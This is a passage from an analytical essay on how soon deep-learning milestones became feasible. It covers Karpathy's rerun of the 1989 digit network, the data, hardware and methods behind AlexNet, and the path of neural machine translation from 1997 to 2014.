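
Karpathy's recipe, which made 32 errors (1.6%), used no more data than the Bell Laboratories group had in 1989 and would have run on the group's workstation, so it was feasible by 1989. By 1995 the group had reached 1.7% on MNIST with LeNet 1, a small network much like that of the companion paper, and 0.9% with LeNet 5. The delay was therefore about six years at most. The group improved its results mostly by using 60,000 training images and, for the best results, larger networks, neither of which Karpathy had allowed himself.

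### The digits that Karpathy could not find

These comparisons rely on MNIST being a fair substitute for the zip-code digits, but MNIST is probably easier. The Postal Service's contractors had used a program to cut the zip codes into single digits, and it sometimes cut badly. A vertical piece of a 7, for example, could look like a 1. LeCun and colleagues called such images "butchered" and estimated that they made up about 2% of the test set, or some 40 images. They kept them in for objectivity, though this limited the accuracy anyone could reach. In the companion paper, LeCun and colleagues blamed faulty cutting for about half of their network's errors and wrong labels for another quarter.

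Karpathy's final scores of 32 and 24 errors are lower than the number of butchered images, so even someone with perfect know-how probably could not have achieved them on the real test. He also started with 82 errors, compared with the original 102, which suggests that his digits were easier.

Karpathy believed the original data had been lost. The programmer raphaelsenn, who later rebuilt the same network, could not find them either and used MNIST instead, as Karpathy had. But a set with exactly 7,291 training and 2,007 test digits, each 16 by 16 pixels and supplied by the AT&T group, is still online, in a version that corrects the slant of the handwriting. Its users regard an error rate of 2.5%, about 50 errors, as excellent. Going from 102 errors to 50 would halve the error rate, and a half is a more believable estimate than 60% of how far later methods could have cut the post office's errors.

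Running Karpathy's changes on those surviving digits would settle the matter with little effort. The later versions of his experiment serve other purposes. For example, Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* is a set of teaching notebooks adapted from his code, so it offers little independent confirmation.

A test on the real digits would still involve an unusually easy task. There are only ten possible answers, and by 1995 the best Bell Laboratories system had an error rate of 0.7% on MNIST, compared with an estimated 0.2% for people. That left little room for improvement, and a small network trained on a few thousand examples could reach most of the achievable accuracy. Modern networks for photographs process about a thousand times as much pixel data per image and have up to a few billion parameters. At that size, training may fail without some of the inventions that Karpathy could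 safely leave out.

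## AlexNet: which ingredient arrived last?

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture shows. A program gets a picture wrong if the correct label is not among its five best guesses. AlexNet got 16.4% of the pictures wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every other entry from 2010 to 2012 got at least 25% wrong.

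Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built the network with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million parameters, about 6,000 times as many as the digit reader of 1989. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which sold to video-game players for about $500 each. One such network got 18.2% of the pictures wrong. Training five took about a month of computing, and averaging them lowered the error to 16.4%. Adding networks trained on extra pictures lowered it to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

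### The parts and their dates

Most of the recipe was several years old by then.

| Ingredient | Date |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Graphics cards fast enough to train AlexNet within weeks | 2006 to 2008 |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics cards | 2007 |
| ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs | 2009 |
| The ImageNet contest | 2010 |
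| ReLU, in the form the Toronto group adopted | 2010 |
| Krizhevsky's convolution code for GPUs | by 2011 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

ReLU and dropout are two of the methods that Karpathy added to the 1989 network. Krizhevsky and his colleagues ranked ReLU as the most important of their network's unusual features. Networks learned several times faster with it than with tanh, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Dropout roughly doubled training time, but the network overfitted badly without it.

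The photographs were harder to get than the digits had been. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) surveys the earlier collections. Caltech 101, from 2004, had 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 pictures of each. The 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories. TinyImages, from 2008, had 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels wide and nobody had checked the labels. The LotusHill collection of 2007 probably came closest to being a substitute. It had detailed labels on 636,748 pictures and video frames, but it was not free.

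The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2006 because she wanted pictures for every noun in English. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database of words, and collected pictures from the web. To check the pictures, the team paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that had opened in late 2005. The collection appeared in 2009 and had grown to 14 million pictures by 2014. AlexNet was trained on the 1.2 million pictures that the contest used, a small part of the collection.

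According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li's group was hardly thinking about neural networks, at a time when many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way to separate categories. Li also met a good deal of scepticism about the project.

### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

Before 2007, anyone who wanted a graphics card to do general arithmetic had to express the problem as a series of drawing operations. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, at Microsoft, trained convolutional networks to read documents this way in 2006, and their card was three to four times as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2007 CUDA let programmers write for the card in a language close to C. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng, at Stanford, reported speed-ups of up to 70 times. They cut the training time of a network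 with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet has, from several weeks to about a day. But their method learned from unlabelled data, so it did not need anything like ImageNet.

The group that came closest worked at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) went back to the plainest kind of network, without convolution, but made it large, with up to 12 million parameters. They trained five versions on slightly distorted copies of the MNIST digits, using a GTX 280 graphics card that ran the training about 40 times as fast as a normal processor. The best network took 114.5 hours to train, compared with about half a year without the card, and got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, slightly better than the previous record of 0.39%.

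They also asked why nobody had published such a simple experiment before. Part of their answer was that deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones. A proper test would have taken weeks or months on a normal computer, so nobody could tell whether deep networks were hopeless or only needed more training. A committee of these networks then lowered the error to 0.31%, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

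By January 2011 the group had convolutional networks running on GTX 480 and GTX 580 graphics cards, 10 to 60 times as fast as on a CPU. Earlier GPU programs had fixed the network's design to suit the card, but the group's program let the user change it. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported the best published results on three image collections, including an error rate of 19.5% on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They considered convolutional networks the best image recognisers of the time, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

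ImageNet had been available for more than a year, and the group had the same model of graphics card that Krizhevsky later used. But at the image size AlexNet used, one pass through the ImageNet contest's training pictures involves about 1,200 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10.

According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), the IDSIA networks won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but the data sets were too small for the victories to change computer-vision researchers' minds. That year, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written GPU code for CIFAR-10, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the code to two GPUs and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

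Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the IDSIA group, has argued for years that others receive credit for its work. His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) describes the ImageNet winner as a variant of his group's networks. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates ReLU to 1969 and deep convolutional networks to 1979, and traces dropout to a method of the 1980s and 1990s. He concedes that promoting his own team's work seems to imply a conflict of interest.

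Schmidhuber's rivals partly support his main point. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that their two-card design somewhat resembled Cireşan's, and they cited the Swiss group's work. The older dates are less relevant here, because nobody could tell from a formula in a 1969 paper that it would make large networks train faster. Schmidhuber himself wrote in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the GPU networks were not a breakthrough in the scientific sense. His case does establish that a second group had most of the ingredients less than two years before AlexNet won. Under the simple model of repeated discovery, a gap that short suggests a short delay, although the two groups were not independent.

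### Two cards from 2008, or from 2006

The date when the hardware became good enough can be worked out from AlexNet's training time. A GTX 580 has a peak speed of 1.581 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Two of them running for five to six days could have done at most

2 × 1.581 × 10¹² × (432,000 to 518,400 seconds) = 1.4 to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The actual amount was smaller. Classifying one picture takes AlexNet about 1.43 × 10⁹ FLOP, learning from it takes about three times as much, and training went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times:

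3 × 1.43 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 = 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Krizhevsky's code therefore achieved a utilisation of roughly 30%. If older cards had done equally well, the run would have taken these times:

| Card | On sale | Peak speed (10⁹ FLOP/s) | Memory | Time on two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1,581 | 3 GB | 5 to 6 days |
| GTX 280 | 2008 | 622 | 1 GB | 13 to 15 days |
| 8800 GTX | 2006 | 346 | 768 MB | 23 to 27 days |

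The peaks for the two older cards are lower than the ones Nvidia advertised, which included an extra multiplication that programs could seldom use.

Utilisation was probably worse on the older cards. In 2011 Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285, a close relative of the GTX 280, though its peak speed was only 1.9 times as high. They credited the newer card's cache, a small, fast memory that saves the programmer much of the work of moving data. If AlexNet's utilisation had fallen by the same proportion, training would have taken 13 to 24 days on the 2008 cards.

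The 2010 experiment with digits suggests much slower training. Cireşan and colleagues reported up to 5 billion parameter updates a second, and each update takes about six operations, so their GTX 280 was running at about 5% of its peak. At that rate, AlexNet would have needed three months on two cards. That is close to a worst case, because the digit network took in one image at a time and used each parameter only once per image. A convolutional network reuses its parameters at every position and can process many images together, which uses more of the card's capacity.

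Memory is a tighter limit than speed. Training AlexNet takes 720 MB to store the value, current gradient and running average of past gradients for each of its 60 million parameters. The outputs of its 650,000 units and their gradients take another 670 MB for a batch of 128 pictures. The real program needed much more than this 1.4 GB, since the network did not fit on one 3 GB card.

With batches of 32 pictures, the same count comes to about 440 MB on each of two cards, so the network would fit on 1 GB cards even if it needed twice that much. It would probably not have fitted on the cards of 2006. A builder could also have bought Nvidia's Tesla C1060 of 2008, a 4 GB card made for scientific computing with the same generation of chip, or used a smaller network. When the Toronto group halved the number of detectors in each convolutional layer and trained on a single card, the error rose by only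 1.2 percentage points, compared with the full network's lead of about ten over the runner-up.

Two 8800 GTX cards cost about $1,200 at launch in late 2006, and two GTX 280 cards cost about $1,300 in 2008. At those prices, the hardware was adequate from 2008, and perhaps from the end of 2006 for a smaller network. Finding the recipe on those cards would have been harder, because fewer training runs would have fit in a year. Krizhevsky had time for at most 60 to 70 full runs in a year of tuning. He would have had time for 15 to 28 on the 2008 cards, and for about 15 on the 2006 cards even at full utilisation.

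### Forty-four times less compute

These times assume the 2012 recipe. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much less compute later designs needed to match AlexNet's performance. They trained a copy of AlexNet, which reached 79.1% accuracy on the five-guess measure, and then trained newer networks until each one did as well. To get the compute used, they multiplied the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures in a pass and the number of passes. Better designs save compute by learning in fewer passes, by doing less arithmetic in each pass, or both.

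| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's 0.38 means each pass took more arithmetic than AlexNet's, but it needed so few passes that it used less arithmetic in total. By 2019 the compute requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain mainly to normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections between layers, automated searches for better designs, and more suitably sized networks.

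The factor of 44 depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its builders had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' learning steps shrank, which alone often made the measured gain two to four times larger. But nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, and such tuning could only have increased the gain.

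A factor of 44 equals 14.4 years of hardware progress if hardware improves 1.3 times a year, or 10.9 years if it doubles every two years. On paper, someone with the know-how of 2019 could therefore have trained a network as good as AlexNet on $1,000 of hardware from 1998 or 2001. The more cautious factor of 30 moves those dates later by little more than a year.

But the largest labelled collections of photographs were still too small to train it on in 2004, and greater efficiency in 2001 could not have made up for a million missing labels. Even if the hardware had been ready in 1998 rather than 2008, AlexNet would therefore still have had to wait until 2009 for its data. The 1998 date also assumes a steady trend in graphics cards through years when nobody could program them for such work. Storing the pictures would have been awkward too, because at AlexNet's resolution the training set takes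 up about 236 GB uncompressed, far more than an ordinary hard drive of 1998 could hold.

Hernandez and Brown point out that their method misses a larger kind of progress. It starts counting only once some system has reached the target, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Including that would require an estimate of how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet's error rate, which nobody has measured. Hernandez and Brown suggest that first achievements of this kind might represent a gain of 100 times or more, and for methods that level off early, the compute needed could be astronomically large.

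### Reading a jump from three contests

AI Impacts extended the trend from earlier contests to estimate how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet's 2012 result equalled. The best entry's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. At that pace, it would have reached 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, which is 7 points lower, or about three years of progress.

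A straight line is a poor model of an error rate, however, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. The jump equals four years of progress if we use the logarithm of the error rate, and six years if we use its reciprocal. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years on any of these measures.

Two earlier contests give only one interval, which is too little to show whether progress was steady. If the winner of 2011 had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same straight-line method would put AlexNet's jump at nearly eight years. If it had scored 24.6%, the jump would be little more than one year. The tests also differed from year to year, and Russakovsky and colleagues record that 321 of the 1,000 categories changed in 2011 and 90 in 2012. The figures fit either a sudden break or a fast but ordinary year, so they are weak evidence about whether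 resources had been lying unused.

### Explanations for the wait

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen blamed the delay on a lack of nerve. He argued that someone attempts an experiment like this only when money and fanaticism together are great enough. Fanaticism is so rare, in his view, that the cost had to fall to about $1,000 before any researcher in the world would try, although many companies could have done it years or even decades earlier. Another commenter replied that it is hard to be fanatical without results.

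The $1,000 figure matches the price of Krizhevsky's two cards, but the timing fits badly, because a pair of adequate cards had cost about $1,300 since 2008, before ImageNet existed. "Decades" cannot be right either. A company in 1995 would have had to pay for a collection of labelled images as well as the computers, when the web had few photographs. The claim is strongest for 2009 to 2012, when several companies had far more than two graphics cards and none produced an AlexNet.

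Karpathy gives almost the opposite explanation in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a Progress Forum post that followed his work on the 1989 network. He argues that computing infrastructure and shared software have limited progress for decades. LeCun would have recognised nearly everything about AlexNet's design in 1989, so Karpathy gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, wrote CUDA, and built the image search and labelling marketplace that ImageNet relied on, and credits the Toronto group with the "final assembly". He cannot think of any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

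His account fits the dates up to 2009. Mechanical Turk, CUDA and suitable graphics cards all arrived between 2005 and 2008, and researchers began to report large speed-ups soon afterwards. But his account does not explain why AlexNet took another three years once the infrastructure was in place.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning took off with the GPU. The digit experiments fit this pattern well, since plain networks had long trailed more complicated methods on MNIST and overtook them once a graphics card made training 40 times faster. But showing that neural networks were merely lucky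 would require testing the rival methods on hardware that suited them equally well.

According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Hinton's own diagnosis was that the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the parameters' starting values stupidly, and they used the wrong kind of non-linearity (the function, such as tanh or ReLU, that each unit applies to its input).

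His figure for computers holds up. AlexNet's training ran at about 10¹² FLOP/s, four million times the speed that LeCun's group got from its workstation in 1989. His figure for data is right for ImageNet as a whole, which has about 1,900 times as many pictures as the 1989 training set, but the contest data used to train AlexNet was only 165 times as large. The last two items, the starting values and the activation function, look less decisive. Cireşan and colleagues set a record with networks of up to nine hidden layers that used tanh and simple random starting values. With tanh, AlexNet's week of training would have taken several times as long, a serious delay but one that a patient builder could have accepted.

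Looking back in 2017, Hinton and his former students kept only data and compute from that list and added prejudice. They wrote that most vision researchers believed people had to design a vision system by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others because a system that learned everything from examples gave no insight into how to design one. According to Hsu, veteran researchers were still unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, after its victory. This testimony comes from the winners, but other sources also report that few people in the field worked on neural networks.

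More attention might not have been enough in 2010, because researchers still lacked dropout. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in 2012, in *Improving Neural Networks by Preventing Co-adaptation of Feature Detectors*, and tested it on the pictures from the 2010 contest. They counted only the program's first guess, which gives much higher error rates than allowing several guesses. Without dropout, their convolutional network got 48.6% wrong, slightly worse than the best rival method at 45.7%. Adding dropout to one layer cut the error to 42.4%, and AlexNet later reached 37.5%. A group that tried ImageNet in 2010 with good GPU code but without dropout might well have only matched the existing methods and concluded that neural networks had no advantage.

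In practice, then, know-how was the last ingredient to arrive. But the earliest feasible date depends only on data and hardware, and the data came last. Someone with the Toronto recipe and about $1,300 for two cards could have started when ImageNet appeared in 2009, and might have finished in 2010 after writing the GPU code. Someone also willing to pay for labels could have started sooner. Li's team took three years to build a much larger collection and spent much of that time working out how to do it, so 1.2 million labelled photographs could plausibly have been ready by 2008, when suitable cards reached the shops. The earliest feasible date for AlexNet is therefore between 2008 and 2010, two to four years before it was built.

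## Neural machine translation: why the attempts of 1997 led nowhere until 2014

In 1997 two research groups in Spain published neural networks that translated sentences. Koehn (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a draft textbook chapter, finds their designs strikingly similar to the systems that dominated the field twenty years later. He gives the standard explanation that nobody trained the early networks on enough text to get beyond toy examples and that the calculations were far beyond the computers of the time, so researchers dropped the idea for almost two decades. Vanmassenhove (2019), in *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, also blames missing data and weak computers, while *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) mentions only hardware. This agreement adds little evidence, because histories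 of this kind tend to repeat each other, and Vanmassenhove's draws on Koehn's chapter.

### Squares and circles

*Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, 1997) described a network with two halves, now called the encoder and the decoder. *Making sense of neural machine translation* (Forcada, 2017) explains the modern version with the sentence "My flight is delayed." The encoder combines a list of numbers for the empty sentence with a list for "My", then combines the result with a list for "flight", and continues until one list represents the whole sentence. The decoder turns that list into Spanish one word at a time, first "Mi", then "vuelo", and so on until it produces an end marker. Both halves are recurrent, meaning that each feeds part of its output back into its next step.

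The 1997 version learned only simple translation tasks. Forcada later called the modern design "coincidentally similar" to his own, which the people who built the modern systems do not seem to have known about. One of their main papers credits a 2013 system as the first to turn a whole input sentence into a list of numbers.

The other group, Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, left a fuller record of its experiments. *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (1997) used an artificial language for describing simple pictures, with sentences such as "a medium light square and a light circle touch a circle". The source and target languages each had about 30 words. On the harder of two tasks, where sentences could also describe adding or removing objects, the network had 80,360 parameters. It translated 53.1% of 6,000 new sentences exactly right after training on 500 sentence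 pairs, and 98.4% after training on 3,000. The best rival method, a learned finite-state model linking input words to output words, reached 48.7% with the same 3,000 pairs.

The network therefore needed less data than its rival, but it took days or even weeks to train, while the rival took minutes. Castaño and colleagues tested only two sizes of training set on one task because training took so long. They suggested representing words more compactly to shorten the training time.

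Their design was also further from the modern one than Forcada and Ñeco's. A single recurrent network produced the translation while the input was still arriving, using a window of up to 14 neighbouring words. It would have struggled with a long sentence whose verb comes at the start in one language and at the end in the other. The group kept publishing variants until at least 2008, still on simple tasks.

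### The system of 2014

Phrase-based translation became the dominant method in the meantime. A phrase-based system learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. It aligns the words in each pair and stores short word sequences with their likely translations in a table. To translate a new sentence, it splits the sentence into sequences from the table and searches for the combination of translations with the best total score. Part of the score comes from a language model, which estimates how natural the result is in the target language. This model can be trained on ordinary text in that language, which is much easier to find than parallel text.

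Researchers usually compare systems by BLEU, which measures how far a translation overlaps with one made by a person. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share *p* of the system's sequences that also occur in the human translation:

BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The length penalty is 1 unless the output is too short. A system with shares of 60%, 40%, 28% and 20% scores 34. Scores from different test sets or languages are not comparable.

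Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained an encoder and a decoder at Google to translate English into French (*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, 2014). Sutskever had helped build AlexNet. The encoder and decoder each used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps, adds and passes on at each step.

| | Castaño and colleagues, 1997 | Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 |
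|---|---|---|
| Input vocabulary | about 30 words | 160,000 words |
| Sentence pairs | up to 3,000 | 12 million |
| Parameters | up to 80,360 | 384 million |
| Training time | days to weeks | about 10 days on 8 GPUs |

The vocabulary, the data and the network had each grown by a factor of 4,000 to 5,000. Yet a single network scored 30.6 BLEU, below the 33.3 of a phrase-based baseline. Two networks together matched the baseline, and five reached 34.8. The best system in the 2014 translation contest scored 37.0 on the same measure. Using five networks to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the baseline gave a score of 36.5, so a hybrid was still the practical choice that year.

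### The 2014 network on older machines

The compute for one network follows from its size. Of the 384 million parameters, 240 million are lists of numbers for individual words, which the program only has to look up. Each English word goes through the encoder's 32 million parameters. Each French word goes through the decoder's 32 million and then an output layer of 80 million, which scores every word in the French vocabulary. Training takes about six operations per parameter, and the data contained 304 million English and 348 million French words:

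English: 6 × 32 × 10⁶ × 304 × 10⁶ = 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per pass

French: 6 × 112 × 10⁶ × 348 × 10⁶ = 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per pass

7.5 passes: 7.5 × 2.9 × 10¹⁷ = 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is almost five times the compute for one AlexNet. On one card, the program processed 1,700 words a second, or about 7.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, roughly a fifth of what a top card of the time could do at its peak. With eight cards it processed 6,300 words a second, only 3.7 times as many. If older chips had achieved the same utilisation and the same gain from working together, one network would have taken these times:

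| Chip | On sale | Peak speed (10⁹ FLOP/s) | One chip | Eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1,581 | 80 days | 22 days |
| GTX 280 | 2008 | 622 | 7 months | 8 weeks |
| 8800 GTX | 2006 | 346 | 1 year | 14 weeks |
| Pentium III, 1 GHz | 2000 | 4 | 87 years | 23 years |

The standard explanation is clearly right about the 1990s. Even with no time lost in communication, 200 Pentium III processors would have needed five months to train a single network, which then did worse than the baseline. The fastest supercomputer of late 2000, ASCI White, had a peak of about 12 × 10¹² FLOP/s and could have trained the network in ten days at the same utilisation. But it belonged to the same weapons laboratory as BlueGene/L, and nobody would have lent it for an experiment whose best results so far came from translating sentences about squares and circles.

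By 2008 the explanation is much weaker. Eight GTX 280 cards cost about $5,200, and five such sets, one for each network, would have finished in two months. Memory would have been tight but probably sufficient, since the parameters take up 1.5 GB and could have been spread over eight 1 GB cards. The weakest assumption is the utilisation, which was probably lower on older cards. At half the utilisation, the five sets would have needed almost four months.

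Later methods reduced the hardware needed. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) describes training systems for 30 translation directions on United Nations documents. Each system took about eight days to train on one GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card. The systems matched or beat phrase-based ones in every direction except French to Spanish. The GTX 1080 has about 5.6 times the peak speed of the GTX 580 (2010) and 26 times that of the 8800 GTX (2006). At equal utilisation, the same training would have taken about six and a half weeks on one GTX 580 and about seven months on one 8800 GTX.

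### How much parallel text was enough?

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much text neural translation needed to overtake statistical translation. They trained English-to-Spanish systems of both kinds on 385.7 million English words and their translations, then on half of that text, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. With the smallest portion, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the English input. It overtook the statistical system at around 15 million words and scored one BLEU point higher at 24 million.

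Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the settings were at fault. Koehn and Knowles had used the same settings, suited to large collections, for every amount of data. Sennrich and Zhang repeated the comparison on German-to-English translations of TED talks, with settings tuned for small collections.

| Experiment | English words | Phrase-based | Neural, usual settings | Neural, tuned |
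|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koehn and Knowles | 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 | |
| | 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 | |
| | 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 | |
| Sennrich and Zhang | 0.1 million | 15.9 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| | 3.2 million | 26.6 | 25.7 | 32.8 |

With the tuned settings, the neural system won at every training-set size tested, including 100,000 words, less than a hundredth of the earlier threshold. At that size, once a package of general improvements was in place, the largest further gains came from cutting the vocabulary from 14,000 to 2,000 word fragments, which added 4.9 points, and from heavier dropout, including dropping whole words at random, which added another 3.4. At 3.2 million words, the general package supplied 6.2 of the 7.1 points gained. It contained dropout, normalisation layers, a deeper recurrent network and two smaller refinements, all dating from 2012 or later.

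The neural system's win at 100,000 words is only mildly impressive, because a score of 16.6 means a poor translation and the phrase-based system was nearly as good. Its six-point lead at 3.2 million words is more relevant. That is still a small collection, which suggests that there was enough data long before anyone knew how to use it.

The phrase-based system's language model complicates both experiments. When Koehn and Knowles trained that model on 2 billion words of Spanish, the phrase-based system scored 30.4 with all the parallel text, and the neural system's lead shrank to 0.7 points. Sennrich and Zhang quote Koehn and Knowles's threshold as more than 100 million words, which probably refers to this stronger version of the phrase-based system. They left extra text out of their own comparison because, they argued, neural systems could by then use it too.

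In the early 2000s, the amount of public parallel text was close to the first threshold of 15 to 24 million words. The early releases of Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, had roughly 20 to 30 million words per language, and IBM had already obtained more than a million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament's bilingual records in the early 1990s. Far more text was available by 2014. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) lists 61 million French words from Europarl, 421 million from the United Nations, and 90 million and 780 million from two web collections. The largest of these became public in 2009, for that year's translation contest.

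The 2014 recipe probably needed text on that scale. Both threshold experiments used attention, which Sutskever and his colleagues did not have, and the Sutskever team's single network still scored below the baseline after training on 304 million English words. Nobody has measured how their design would have done with 24 million. When there was enough data therefore depends heavily on the recipe: about 2009 for the 2014 recipe, the early 2000s for the 2017 one, and possibly the early 1990s for the 2019 one.

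Needing less text also means needing less compute. By a rough count, a network like Koehn and Knowles's uses 50 million parameters for each English word and its Spanish counterpart. Ten passes over 24 million words would then take

6 × 50 × 10⁶ × 24 × 10⁶ × 10 = 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

or about a thirtieth of one of Google's 2014 networks. One 8800 GTX from 2006 could have done that in 12 days at a utilisation of a fifth. Twenty Pentium III computers would have taken about two months, if they shared the work perfectly.

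### Old ideas and new ones

The 2014 method contained few new ideas. Its builders called it "a straightforward application" of the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997, the same year as the Spanish translators. They trained it with plain gradient descent, without dropout, ReLU or Adam. To keep occasional huge updates from ruining the training, they limited the size of each update, a technique they took from recent work.

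The main trick in "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) was to feed in the English sentence backwards. This raised a single network's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, because it put the first English words close to the first French words, which made the connection easier to learn. The trick needs no extra computation, and anyone could have tried it in 1997. But it would have made little difference on short sentences about circles, and it was only worth looking for once someone had a large network that nearly worked.

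Limited computing power probably explains better than a shortage of ideas why the LSTM went unused in translation for almost 17 years. The LSTM was designed for the problem that long sentences cause, since ordinary recurrent networks have trouble connecting an output with an input many steps earlier. However, an LSTM layer needs about four times as much calculation as a plain recurrent layer of the same width, and Castaño and colleagues were already waiting weeks for a plain network to train. Before 2006, a researcher who used an LSTM for translation would still have had a toy system, and it would have taken longer to train.

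Neural networks first returned to translation in a smaller role. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues introduced a neural language model, which predicts a word from a fixed number of preceding words. From 2006 Schwenk and colleagues used such models to choose among translations proposed by a phrase-based system. According to Koehn's chapter, Schwenk's work of 2007 brought large improvements in public evaluations, but others were slow to adopt it, mainly because it needed so much computation. Many groups had no GPUs or did not know how to use them. In *20 Years of WMT*, a talk on the history of the field's main contest, Koehn (2025) dates the use of neural language models in the contest to 2011.

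That delay of about four years is the best evidence from the period that hardware still held people back after 2006. Neither ignorance nor prejudice explains the slow uptake very well, because the method was public, fitted into existing systems and improved the scores. The delay also shows that the relevant limit was the hardware an ordinary translation group owned and could program, which lagged behind what was on sale.

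Kalchbrenner and Blunsom went further in 2013 and built a fully neural system, which used a convolutional network to condense the input sentence. In 2014 groups in Montreal and at Google followed with recurrent encoders. The models in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) needed only 500 MB of memory, which a graphics card of 2006 could have held, though training takes more. But their translations quickly got worse as sentences became longer. The encoder had to compress every sentence, whatever its length, into a list of numbers of the same size. Sutskever and colleagues reported no such trouble, which they attributed to reversing the word order of the input. Their network was also much larger.

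Attention removed the bottleneck. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio kept the encoder's list for every position in the source sentence instead of only the last one. Before producing each word, the decoder gives every position a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

context = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

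Here *h*₁ is the list for the first position and *a*₁ is its weight. When the next Spanish word should be "vuelo", a trained network puts most of the weight on "flight". Training adjusts the weighting along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to mark which words correspond.

Attention is the strongest candidate for a missing idea. It needed no new hardware, and Koehn credits it with making neural translation competitive. Translation researchers already knew a similar idea, because since about 1990 they had been matching words between languages as the first step in building a statistical system. But attention fixes a weakness that appears only in networks good enough to translate short sentences from an open vocabulary. Nobody had such a network before 2013, and attention followed about a year after the first ones appeared.

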